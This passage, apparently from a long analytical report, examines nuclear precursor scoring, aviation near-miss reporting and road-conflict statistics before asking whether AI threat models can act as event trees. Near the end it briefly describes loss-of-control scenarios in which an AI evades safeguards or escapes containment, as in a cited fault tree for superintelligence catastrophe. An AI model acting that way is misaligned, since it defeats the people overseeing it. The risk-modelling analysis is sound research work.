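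Their estimate for auxiliary feedwater, which cools a pressurised-water reactor when the main feedwater stops, shows how much such data can depend on judgement. They found eight failures of the whole system in eleven years. They counted each as 1 if nobody could have fixed it within 20 to 30 minutes, as 0.5 if someone could have fixed it at the equipment itself, and as 0.1 if an operator could easily have fixed it from the control room. The total was 6.1. The companies reported failures but not successful starts, so Minarick and Kukielka assumed 12 tests a year at each plant and added some demands during shutdowns, which gave about 5,600 demands. Dividing 6.1 by 5,600 gives a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³. Minarick told the commissioners that he could not confirm the 5,600 from the information at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where he did the work.

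Analysts today have far more failure data. Hunter could draw on 372 common-cause failures when judging the Sequoyah diesels, and in 2015 NRC staff were updating the data in all 75 of the agency's SPAR models. For pumps, valves and diesels, this is ordinary statistical evidence, and analysts can find out when their estimates are wrong. Industry averages can still be far off for one plant. NRC reviewers of the 1982 report noted that the same system can be ten times less available at one plant than at another.

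### Review by experts and companies

In 2010 NRC staff and industry experts reviewed two SPAR models, one for each main type of American reactor, against a professional standard for plant risk models. The reviewers called the models' structure robust and well developed and suggested improvements. NRC staff finished the high-priority improvements by August 2015. To check its SPAR models, the agency relies on its own quality checks and on comparing the results with the companies' results, down to the leading combinations of failures. It does not formally hold SPAR models to the technical requirements it sets for companies' models when a company wants to change its licence.

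The agency's 1990 study of five plants received a more elaborate review. The Commission set up an outside committee in 1989 to examine the second draft, as Taylor records in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

Plant companies often know things about their plants that outside analysts don't. Dairyland Power, which ran a small reactor at La Crosse in Wisconsin, objected to the 1982 report's scores for three losses of offsite power there. It said the analysts had misunderstood the plant's shutdown condenser, which removes heat when the normal route is unavailable. Oak Ridge acknowledged errors in the event trees and found that correcting them would cut one score 150-fold, from 1.8 × 10⁻² to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Companies have much more reason to report mistakes that inflate their scores than mistakes that lower them.

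Agreement after such a review is weaker evidence than it looks. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, run joint projects to resolve differences between the agency's models and the companies', which removes mistakes but also gives both sides the same assumptions. Disagreement can also persist. In 1983 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which gives the Commission independent advice, expected that two groups of analysts would still get very different scores from identical event trees, because so much depended on their judgement.

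### Corrections from operating events

An operating event can reveal a gap in a risk model that a review of documents may miss. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) compared recent precursors with the risk studies that every plant company had carried out at the NRC's request. About 15 per cent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved initiating events or conditions that the studies did not specifically include. Three of the five precursors in 1997 involved failure mechanisms that the studies had not explicitly considered. At Oconee 3, for example, low water in a storage tank damaged two high-pressure injection pumps.

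Most of these omissions were new ways for a known system to fail. Robert Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, had seen the same pattern in the programme's early results. He concluded in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that analysts could have predicted most of the accident sequences behind the precursors, but could not reasonably be expected to list every failure that might set one off. An analyst can usually fix such a gap by adding an entry to a fault tree.

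Analysts have to add a branch to the event tree before they can give some events a meaningful score. In January 2012, a switchyard insulator broke at Byron 2 and left one of the three phases of the offsite power supply open. The plant's protective relays did not detect a loss of power, so the diesels did not take over, and the unbalanced supply tripped the motors of running pumps. The operators diagnosed the problem and disconnected the supply by hand after about eight minutes, and the diesels then picked up the load. An event tree with branches only for offsite power being present or lost cannot represent a supply that is present but unusable.

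NRC staff do make such changes. In fiscal year 2015 they adjusted about 30 SPAR models to suit particular events or inspection findings, and also made major updates to six models. Their goal was 10 to 12 major updates a year, but even at that pace each of the 75 models would get one only about every seven years.

Analysts cannot learn from events that screening has rejected. NRC's *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit Nos. 1 and 2, Draft 1982-83 Precursor Report* (1996) lists the grounds for rejecting events from 1982 and 1983, which the programme analysed years late. Analysts dropped any event that involved only an error in a plant's earthquake design. They also did not score events during cold shutdown, because the event reports gave too little information about the state of the plant, but they described 16 potentially significant cold shutdown events in an appendix.

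### The 1982 estimate and its critics

None of this shows that the predicted accident rate for a whole plant is right. The 1975 study estimated the frequency of core melting at about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978, Harold Lewis's review group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had greatly understated its error bounds.

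Minarick and Kukielka produced the first estimate based on operating events. They went through about 19,400 event reports, studied 529 in detail, classed 169 as precursors and ranked them by the probability of severe core damage. They then re-read a random tenth of the reports and estimated that they had found about 83 per cent of the precursors. They used these probabilities to calculate that American reactors had suffered severe core damage at a rate of between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or once in about 220 to 590 reactor-years.

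This was 30 to 90 times the 1975 figure. Part of the gap came from definitions, since the 1975 study counted melting and the new one counted severe core damage. Duke Power, a utility that objected to several scores for its own plants, thought that difference alone accounted for about a factor of ten.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, published a rebuttal in September 1982. Its reviewers argued the estimate was about 30 times too high. They said the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, some of the failures were irrelevant, and the analysts gave operators too little credit for improvising. They also took into account safety improvements plants had made since 1979.

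NRC staff thought the factor of 30 did not apply to the overall frequency. INPO's reviewers had apparently got it by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the summed scores of the other leading precursors, some of which involved no initiating event. Using the same calculation for both sides' numbers, the staff found that they differed by a factor of four to seven. The table shows the estimates that include Three Mile Island, as frequencies per reactor-year. The period covered 432 reactor-years, so the accident contributes 1/432 in the first column.

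| Source of the estimated frequency | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other leading precursors with an initiating event | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total, including ordinary losses of feedwater | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

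Two groups of specialists differed by a factor of about 100 on how close the Browns Ferry fire came to core damage, and by a factor of about 700 on Rancho Seco, where a dropped light bulb short-circuited the power supply to control room instruments. INPO cut the contribution of Three Mile Island by spreading it over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, including other countries and later years. The NRC staff objected that INPO had not looked for precursors in the additional years.

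Three events account for about 84 per cent of the 1982 total. Minogue argued for leaving them out because the industry had fixed the faults behind them, and said the result was then "not inconsistent" with the published plant studies, which averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The fixes are a good reason not to expect the same accident again, but a weaker reason to drop the events from the estimate. The next accident is also likely to come from a fault that nobody has fixed yet, and if analysts remove each surprise afterwards, the estimate will always look reassuring.

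After the reviews, the analysts lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. A preliminary analysis of 1980 and 1981 gave about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The follow-up report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, also found a lower rate for those two years, although it could not show that every contributing decrease was statistically significant.

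Minogue ranked the list of serious events as the programme's most reliable use and the estimate of core damage frequency as its least reliable. Analysts can observe how often plants lose offsite power, but they have to extrapolate more at each later step in the event tree, and core damage is the last step.

### Counting the same risk twice

Another problem with the 1982 total, which Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged, is that adding up precursor scores counts some of the risk more than once. They thought this might have inflated their result by as much as a factor of three, and some NRC reviewers thought by considerably more.

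To see why, suppose that many copies of the toy plant suffer 10,000 losses of offsite power between them, and an analyst scores every one. Mechanics always find out why a diesel failed, so a single failure scores 5 × 10⁻³.

| What the diesels did | Number of events | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ran | 9,007 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 |
| One failed | 948 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 |
| Both failed | 45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
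| All events | 10,000 | | 13.3 |

According to the model, 4.5 of the 10,000 cases should end in core damage, because both diesels fail in 45 and power returns too late in a tenth of those. The scores add up to 13.3, about three times as much, because the analyst has counted the double failure as a possibility each time both diesels ran, as a more likely one each time one failed, and again when it happened. If the analyst also gave each of the 4.5 accidents a score of 1, as the 1982 estimate did for Three Mile Island, the total would be about 17.

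The overcount grows with the number of safeguards. For an independent safeguard that fails with probability p, the analyst enters 1 when it fails and p when it works, which averages p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). The true value is p, so each safeguard multiplies the sum by 2 − p, which is nearly 2 when p is small. Two diesels with p = 0.05 and no shared cause inflate the sum by a factor of 1.95², or about 3.8.

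Including scores for broken equipment counts the same risk a further time. If each diesel's failure probability of 0.05 came entirely from faults that stay hidden until a test, each diesel would be out of action 5 per cent of the time. Their ΔCDPs would add up to 2 × 0.05 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.35 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which equals the plant's entire core damage frequency. This is why NRC staff insisted in 1983 that only events with an initiating event belong in an estimate of core damage frequency.

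The analyst could count correctly by giving every loss of offsite power the average score of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, whatever the diesels did, or by counting only the 45 double failures at 0.1 each. Both methods give a total of 4.5. The first method depends almost wholly on the model, so it hardly tests the model. The second depends more on observation, but the toy plant has a double failure only about every 7,400 years. NRC reviewers proposed dividing each sequence into an observed part and a postulated part, but the analyst has to choose the division before seeing the data to avoid bias. The advisory committee saw several proposals and thought none was "unequivocally 'the right one'".

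Double counting matters when someone adds the event scores and treats the sum as an accident rate, but it does not affect the score of a single event or the ranking of events. In 1998 Travers reported that the programme's yearly index had averaged 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year since 1992, compared with an average core damage frequency of 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the companies' studies. He found the two consistent to an order of magnitude but "not sufficient to verify" the companies' figures, since double counting raised the index and missing scenarios lowered it. The index also varied widely, from 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ in 1994 to 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 1997.

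### Too few accidents to check the total

The most direct test of a plant risk model would be to compare its predicted frequency of core damage with the number of core damage accidents. Bernero told the commissioners that they could not wait for enough core melts to do this, and more than four decades later there are still too few.

In 2016, Siu and colleagues reported one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. That count gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the accident rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year, with the top more than 200 times the bottom. All the recent plant estimates they reviewed fall inside this interval, and so would an estimate ten times the median of those estimates, which was 5 × 10⁻⁵. The calculation also assumes that all plants had the same constant rate, although designs, procedures and training changed a great deal after 1979.

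More operating time will not help soon. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the accident rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, a fleet would have to run for about 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take a hundred reactors 600 years. The plants would change over that time, so the estimate would be an average over reactors that no longer existed.

### What the event trees leave out

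A model with good data in every branch can still be missing branches. SPAR models at first covered only failures that began inside the plant. NRC staff finished adding earthquakes to all of them in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. In 2024, most of the models still did not cover internal fires or internal floods, although the Browns Ferry fire has the programme's highest score.

If a fire trips a reactor, analysts can model that event. The lack of fires in a plant's model matters more when they calculate a ΔCDP. A diesel generator that is broken for eight months leaves the plant less able to cope with a fire during that time, and a model without fires leaves out that risk. The analyst then has to judge it from the company's fire studies or, failing those, from submissions from the mid-1990s. The same broken generator can therefore score lower at a plant whose model is less complete.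 Scores since 2018 also include earthquake risk that earlier ones mostly left out, which makes scores harder to compare over time.

Human error is harder to add to a plant risk model than earthquakes are. According to Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, few if any reactor engineers before Three Mile Island would have believed that operators could miss the signs of a stuck-open relief valve, or would cut back the water supply while the reactor was short of water. Minogue thought that an analyst could readily have predicted the systems and functions involved in the accident, but that the models dealt poorly with "errors of commission", in which an operator does something harmful instead of failing to do something useful. A fault tree can easily include "operator fails to start pump", but an operator can do the wrong thing in a great many ways, and the analyst has to imagine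 each one.

The Fukushima accident shows how a risk model can underestimate risk when it leaves out a shared cause of several failures. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the offsite power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its diesel generators and much of its electrical equipment. The cores of three reactors melted. Multiplying separate probabilities for losing the grid, losing the diesels and failing to restore power gives a very small number, but at Fukushima the earthquake and the tsunami it caused led to all three.

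If a flood of that kind struck the toy plant once in 1,000 years, it would add 10⁻³ a year to the core damage frequency, about 74 times as much as everything else in the model combined. Decades of diesel tests in dry buildings would not reveal this risk, so the owner could have excellent data on every component and still underestimate the total by a factor of more than 70.

### How much the gaps matter

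Critics and defenders of plant risk models agree that the models are incomplete but disagree about how much this undermines the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the results unrealistic and objects that plant risk studies consider only damage to the reactor core, although irradiated fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious hazard. Better failure data would not fix this omission, because the studies use core damage as the end state.

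Defenders can reply that the missing sequences are probably a small part of the total. The Lewis group wrote that unidentified sequences might add "a small increment" to the risk. The companies' studies missed 15 per cent of precursors, which partly supports that view. But precursors are a sample of fairly frequent events. A hazard that occurs once in 1,000 years and defeats every safeguard at once may leave few precursors, or none that anyone recognises, so a low count of surprises is poor evidence against it.

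The better defence is that the NRC seldom needs the total when it scores an event. Omitting a sequence that would happen whether or not the broken part worked does not change the ΔCDP, as with the vessel rupture in the light-bulb example. An omitted flood that destroys the diesels anyway does not affect the score of a broken diesel. But if the model omits a fire that the diesel would have helped the plant survive, the score is too low. Some omissions therefore distort the score, but the method is still more reliable for comparing faults than for predicting accidents.

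In his letter, Minogue makes a similar argument about the 1982 report. Reviewers had raised substantive questions about the scores, but he still considered the list "reasonably defensible" as the fifty or so most serious of 19,400 reported events. A regulator choosing where to send inspectors can use such a ranking even if every score is several times too high. Errors that vary from event to event, such as the factor of 700 over Rancho Seco, do more harm because they can change the order.

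A nuclear plant's risk model is validated only in a limited sense. Engineers have tested its parts, the regulator and the companies can both run it and argue over the same entries, and operating events have repeatedly led analysts to correct it. Nobody has validated the model as a whole, and at present rates accidents are too rare for anyone to do so. A risk model for AI would therefore need testable parts and a way for analysts to correct it after incidents, but not proof that its total risk estimate was right.

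## Precursor programmes that use no plant model

Aviation and road safety programmes study near misses without event trees or fault trees. Pilots report near misses to experts, who look for patterns. Road engineers measure how narrowly vehicles missed each other and use this to estimate how often vehicles will collide. If either method can replace a plant risk model, then the first premise of the argument about AI, that precursor analysis needs a system risk model, is wrong.

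### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early in bad weather. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but according to the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), it had no established way to warn other airlines.

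The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. NASA manages it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, funds it. Reporting is voluntary. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, pilots send most of the reports, and they may describe anything they consider significant except accidents and deliberate violations. ASRS staff remove the names of people and airlines so nobody can use a report for discipline or a lawsuit. Pilots who report an event in which they may have broken a rule also get limited immunity. The FAA can still act against them but will not suspend their certificates.

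The immunity affects what pilots send in. Some reports are a few lines about a missed altitude, apparently filed only for protection. Others explain at length how a near accident happened, and some pilots report dangers that involved no violation, though they gain nothing by doing so.

The analysts are mostly retired pilots and air traffic controllers. They sort the reports by safety significance and pick out urgent hazards and events that deserve closer study. They sometimes phone the person who reported an event but do not investigate it independently. Most of their discoveries come from searching the database. After an accident, they look for near accidents in similar conditions. After a striking near accident, they look for others like it, form a hypothesis about the cause and pass it to the FAA. They also publish instructive cases in a newsletter for people who work in aviation.

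Like the NRC's analysts, those at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ask what could have happened, but they answer from experience rather than calculating the probability of a crash. The volume of reports would make detailed calculations difficult anyway. In the early 2000s ASRS received about 2,900 reports a month, far more than American nuclear plants now file in a year, and had the resources to log only 15 to 20 per cent of them.

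### The Boeing 757's wake

An aircraft's wings leave spinning columns of air, called wake vortices, that can roll a following aircraft. ASRS analysts read reports from skilled pilots who had almost lost control while following a Boeing 757 at the prescribed distance. They noticed this pattern without using a fault tree to decide where to look.

On 18 December 1992 a Cessna Citation business jet was following a 757 towards Billings, Montana, when it rolled and dived into the ground, killing all eight people on board. ASRS staff raised the 757 problem with the FAA in a conference call the next month and again at a meeting in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Knew of 757 Wake Danger* (1994). On 15 December 1993 another small jet crashed behind a 757 at Santa Ana, California, killing five people. A week later the FAA told controllers to warn pilots landing behind 757s.

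Tamuz writes that the ASRS data never reached the right decision makers at the FAA, but the newspaper's account suggests that some officials had heard the warning and did not think it urgent. Tony Broderick, a senior FAA official, said there was nothing "alarming" in the information the agency had. ASRS can advise the FAA but cannot make it act. An estimate of how many crashes to expect might have been harder to dismiss, but the ASRS analysts had none.

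Other people had noticed the problem earlier. In 1990 American government researchers flew a 757 past an instrumented tower and measured air moving at 326 feet per second in its wake, faster than behind any other aircraft they had tested. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had collected wake reports since 1972, and in 1991 it told a conference in Washington that 757s had an unusually high rate of incidents.

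The reports were right about the danger but a poor guide to its cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, examined five encounters with 757 wakes. Its *Safety Issues Related to Wake Vortex Encounters During Visual Approach to Landing* (1994) found little evidence that the 757's wake was much stronger than its weight would suggest. It put more blame on the FAA's weight classes, air traffic control procedures and pilot training. The FAA's "large" class ran from 12,500 to 300,000 pounds, so it included both the 13,000-pound Citation and the 255,000-pound 757 at Billings. The standard separation within a class was only three nautical miles, while British rules required six for this pair. The Citation's pilot had accepted responsibility for keeping his own distance and was 2.78 miles behind when his plane rolled. The investigators thought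 the missing 0.22 miles, about six seconds of flight, would have made little difference to the wake.

The ASRS reports could not show how common such encounters were, or whether they became rarer after the FAA's warning. The NTSB investigators pointed out that pilots did not have to report wake encounters, and that some pilots knew the reporting system better than others or were more willing to use it. ASRS similarly cautions its users that if it received 881 reports of one kind of event in a year, they would know only that at least 881 such events had occurred.

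Suppose pilots meet 1,000 dangerous wakes in one year and report 5 per cent of them. The next year, after a well-publicised crash, they meet 800 and report 10 per cent. Reports rise from 50 to 80, although encounters have fallen by a fifth.

Comparisons between aircraft have the same weakness. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) describes a later ASRS study of 166 wake encounters reported since April 1995, in which the 757 caused 22 per cent of the encounters and the Boeing 727 caused 12 per cent. These shares don't measure relative danger, because they don't account for how many aircraft flew behind each type, and pilots may have been more likely to report a 757 after the publicity of 1993.

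Accident records are more complete, but they accumulate slowly. The Flight Safety Foundation (2002) reported 130 wake turbulence accidents from 1983 to 2000, 14 of them fatal. That is fewer than one fatal accident a year, so the FAA would have to wait many years to see from fatal accidents alone whether a new separation rule had worked.

### From near-collisions to crash rates

Road engineers can assign a probability to a near miss without a fault tree, because they can measure how close two vehicles came to colliding. They use measures that fall to zero in a collision. One is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Another is post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one vehicle leaving a spot and a second vehicle, on a crossing path, reaching it.

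Engineers then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating how often a quantity will reach levels that observers have rarely or never seen. In one common version, the analyst keeps only the conflicts with a time to collision below a cutoff of c seconds and fits a curve to them. Extending the curve to zero gives R, the fraction of these conflicts that would be collisions:

R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ)

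Here σ describes the spread of the observed times, and ξ describes the shape of the curve's tail. Multiplying R by the number of such conflicts in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

Small errors in ξ matter a great deal. Suppose a camera at a junction records ten conflicts below 1.5 seconds in each eight-hour day, or 3,650 a year, and σ is 0.4.

| Fitted value of ξ | Fraction of conflicts that are collisions | Crashes per year |
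|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.0040 | 15 |
| −0.20 | 0.00098 | 3.6 |
| −0.25 | 0.000015 | 0.06 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the curve ends before it reaches zero seconds, so the model treats a crash as impossible.

Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, tested a version of this method on 12 intersections with traffic lights in Indiana. They filmed each one for eight hours, measured post-encroachment times from the video and estimated the number of right-angle crashes over four years. They fitted the curves without crash records, so they could check the estimates against the daytime crashes recorded from 1997 to 2000.

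At some intersections the estimates were close to the number of recorded crashes, such as 6.5 against 6 and 9.6 against 7. At the intersection with the most crashes, the estimate was 35.6 against 18. At six intersections the estimate was zero, although five of them had 16 crashes between them. The 90 per cent intervals were also very wide, running from 0 to 123 for the estimate of 6.5. The standard errors of ξ were between 0.056 and 0.225, and in the hypothetical junction above a change of 0.05 can alter the result more than sixtyfold. Songchitruksa and Tarko concluded from a simulation that a few weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as those from three years of crash records.

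The worst estimate was 387 crashes, at an intersection that had seven. Traffic there often backed up at peak hours, and slow vehicles crossed one another's paths with very short gaps. Songchitruksa and Tarko thought this was the probable cause of the error. A short gap between two slow cars is much less dangerous than the same gap at speed, but the measure is the same for both, so more filming would not fix the problem.

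In a more recent test, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) modelled five intersections in Leeds with two traffic simulators. One used drivers that followed fixed rules, and the other had learned to imitate drivers from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They ran both at realistic traffic volumes and used an extreme value model to estimate crash rates from the simulated conflicts.

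The conflicts from the machine learning simulator gave predictions in line with police records for 2021 to 2023. Those from the rule-based simulator gave no meaningful predictions, presumably because nobody had adjusted its driving rules to the five sites. Predictions based on the crashes that the machine learning simulator itself produced were also poor. Liu and colleagues had expected this, because the recordings contain too few real crashes for the simulator to learn much about how they happen. Matching the traffic volume did not guarantee realistic conflicts, and without police records it would have been hard to tell which simulator to trust.

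The statistical route needs a physical measure that falls steadily towards zero as an accident approaches. It also assumes, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states, that the process behaves smoothly enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. Finally, it needs enough recorded accidents to check the extrapolation. Songchitruksa and Tarko note that people who use the same theory for sea levels or wind speeds can hardly check their forecasts, because the events they predict are so far beyond the record.

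A nuclear plant fails both tests. Engineers can measure the depth of water over the fuel, but it hardly ever changes in the events that the NRC scores. When the Sequoyah diesel broke down during testing, the reactor cores were cooled as well as usual. The danger came from losing a safeguard that nobody needed at the time, and only a model of the plant can convert that loss into a probability. There have also been far too few core damage accidents to provide a check.

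### Broad and narrow definitions

The National Academy of Engineering committee that reviewed precursor programmes in several industries defined precursors as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This covers broken equipment, human errors, earthquakes and hurricanes. The NRC's definition, with its numerical threshold, is much narrower. Analysts can apply the committee's definition without a model, but it gives them no way to settle any disagreement about whether an event could lead to an accident.

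Narrow definitions can exclude events that matter. Tamuz recounts that air traffic controllers once failed to report a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. An FAA computer system detects when aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Its counts are more reliable than those from voluntary reports, but it mostly finds dangers that people already know about. ASRS uses a looser definition, so it can pick up a hazard that nobody has thought to define.

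A broad definition produces many reports, and the National Academy of Engineering committee warned that false alarms can overwhelm a programme and lead people to think it has little value. The committee did not recommend one definition for every industry, but it noted that a precise definition may be impossible for new technologies or for systems without a quantitative risk analysis. AI fits both descriptions, so anyone collecting AI incident reports today would probably have to start with a broad definition.

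### Finding hazards and ranking them

People can find a hazard and warn others about it without a model. After the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the plant's managers documented the event and learned from it, but they did not warn other plants, including Three Mile Island. A newsletter like the one ASRS publishes could have carried the warning without scoring the event.

Ranking events is harder. In April 1993 a Boeing 737 rolled violently 1.35 miles behind a 757 at Denver but landed safely. The Citation at Billings was twice as far behind and crashed. Ranking the two events by distance would put Denver first because the 737 was closer, but distance leaves out how easily a wake can roll the following aircraft.

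To compare pairs of aircraft, the NTSB staff combined the strength of the leader's wake with the follower's resistance to rolling, both estimated from landing weights. They found that a Citation behind a 757 had eight times the risk of losing control that a 757 had behind a Boeing 747 at the same distance. The FAA and Boeing had objected to reclassifying the 757 as a heavy aircraft. The change would have given smaller aircraft more room behind a 757, but it would also have let 757s follow 747s more closely, which they thought too risky. The investigators replied that if so, the existing risk to a Citation was unacceptable too. The calculation needed no fault tree, but it was still a model, and the staff could not have compared these risks from incident reports alone.

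Without a model or an accident record, people can also misread a long run of harmless events. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, pieces of foam from the external tank had struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. As the strikes continued without disaster, NASA's managers came to see them as an acceptable risk. Ten years before the accident, a probabilistic risk assessment by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had concluded that foam damage to the heat shield was likely enough to deserve attention. The number of strikes could support either view, since each strike showed both that foam came loose and that the orbiter had survived.

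Thresholds and totals have the same requirement. ASRS can set a cutoff, but the share of reports it logs depends on its resources, and a total of its reports would reflect how much people report as much as how much danger there is. The first premise of the argument about AI is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover all precursor analysis. It holds for scoring, except that engineers can do without a model of how the system fails where they can measure closeness to the accident directly and have enough accidents to check the result.

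## Could AI threat models serve as the event tree?

AI has no measure like time to collision and no record of catastrophes, so scoring an AI incident the way the NRC scores a failed diesel generator requires something that can serve as an event tree. The closest thing AI researchers write is a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model sets out, step by step, how an AI system could lead to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats this as half of risk modelling, in which researchers build scenarios that trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. It uses "threat modeling" only where somebody intends the harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) also applies the term to loss of control, in which an AI system evades safeguards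 or pursues goals its developers did not intend.

A threat model for a ransomware attack carried out with an AI model describes the criminal group, the kind of company it targets, the steps from finding a way into the network to locking the files, and the loss that follows. An analyst can redraw it as an event tree by turning each step into a question, such as whether the group got in or whether it reached the important machines. The attacker's success at a step is a safeguard's failure, so the path on which every step succeeds matches the path in a nuclear plant's event tree on which every safety function fails.

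| Part | Plant risk model | AI threat model |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Core damage, which engineers define by temperature or water level | A harm that the analyst chooses, in deaths, dollars or loss of human control |
| Initiating event | A disturbance that operators notice, such as a loss of offsite power | An attempt by a person, or an action by an AI system, which may go unnoticed |
| Barriers | Pumps, valves and diesels that technicians test regularly | The AI model's refusals, filters, monitoring, the target's defences, the police |
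| Success criteria | One pump out of three, from heat transfer calculations | How much skill or help an attacker needs at each step, mostly from expert opinion |
| Probabilities | Failure counts from decades of tests and operation | Patchy incident records, test scores and expert estimates |
| Completeness | A short list of safety functions on which every path depends | An open list of paths |

Threat models fall furthest short of event trees on success criteria. Engineers can determine by calculation and experiment whether a plant needs one diesel generator or two. The equivalent question in a threat model is how much an attacker must know, or how much of the work an AI model must do, for a step to succeed. Hackers and biologists can give informed opinions on this, but they have no calculation that would settle a disagreement.

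### Trees without numbers, and numbers without trees

Researchers were drawing fault trees for AI catastrophe ten years ago. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a scenario in which people build an AI that improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than they are, gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

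- an AI can in principle improve itself to that level;
- someone builds an AI able to start the process;
- containment fails, so that the AI gains decisive power;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

At this level of the tree, the six conditions form a single minimal cutset, since removing any one of them prevents the accident. Planners can use this to see where to intervene, and Barrett and Baum hoped the model would also help people choose which precursor events to monitor. But they gave no probabilities, because they thought the values were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. If an AI system escaped its confinement, an analyst could mark the containment branch as failed but could not calculate how much more likely the catastrophe had become.

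Some of the missing probabilities can only be degrees of belief. A utility can start a diesel generator a thousand times and count the failures, but whether an AI can improve itself to superintelligence is a single fact about the world. The conditions are also not independent. A developer in a hurry might neglect both containment and safe goals, and multiplying separate probabilities for the two would then understate the risk that both fail, as it does for two generators with the same bad fuel.

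Barrett and Baum also declined to define a major global catastrophe, because the definition involves moral questions such as the value of future generations. For the sake of the model, they assumed only that the existence of a superintelligence with power over humanity is not itself a catastrophe. Readers who disagree would need a different top event.

AI companies have mostly done the reverse, measuring what their systems can do without an event tree to put the measurements in. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company has to respond, for example by tightening security or pausing deployment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects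 that a company that measures only capability cannot know how far its safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are sufficient. Many thresholds are also vague. Jackson and colleagues cite the phrase "meaningful uplift", which means real help to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right worry but gives no figure that anyone could enforce consistently.

A capability threshold is more like a nuclear plant's operating limit than an event tree. Calvert Cliffs may run for 14 days with one diesel generator out of action, and operators can apply that rule without any calculation. Such limits are useful, and Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. But a limit cannot rank incidents. Two AI models that cross the same threshold may differ greatly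 in who can use them and what safeguards remain, and an incident with a model just below the threshold would get no rating.

Touzet and colleagues see this split between scenarios and measurements as a general weakness of the field. Published scenarios tend to address one kind of risk and seldom cover the full path from hazard to harm. Published estimates tend to be capability scores, which are inputs to a risk model. Researchers also often quantify what they can measure rather than what matters in the scenarios.

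*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method can't be applied to AI unchanged. Engineers can break a power system into generators, breakers and transformers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided into parts with their own failure rates. Its behaviour also changes when developers retrain it, and it may fail in ways the analysis left out. The paper compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In the paper's method, assessors trace paths from features of an AI system to harms in society, working both forwards and backwards. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their reasoning.

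Bands are an honest way to express weak evidence, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If an analyst gave each of five steps a band whose top was ten times its bottom, the top of the product's band would be 100,000 times its bottom.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

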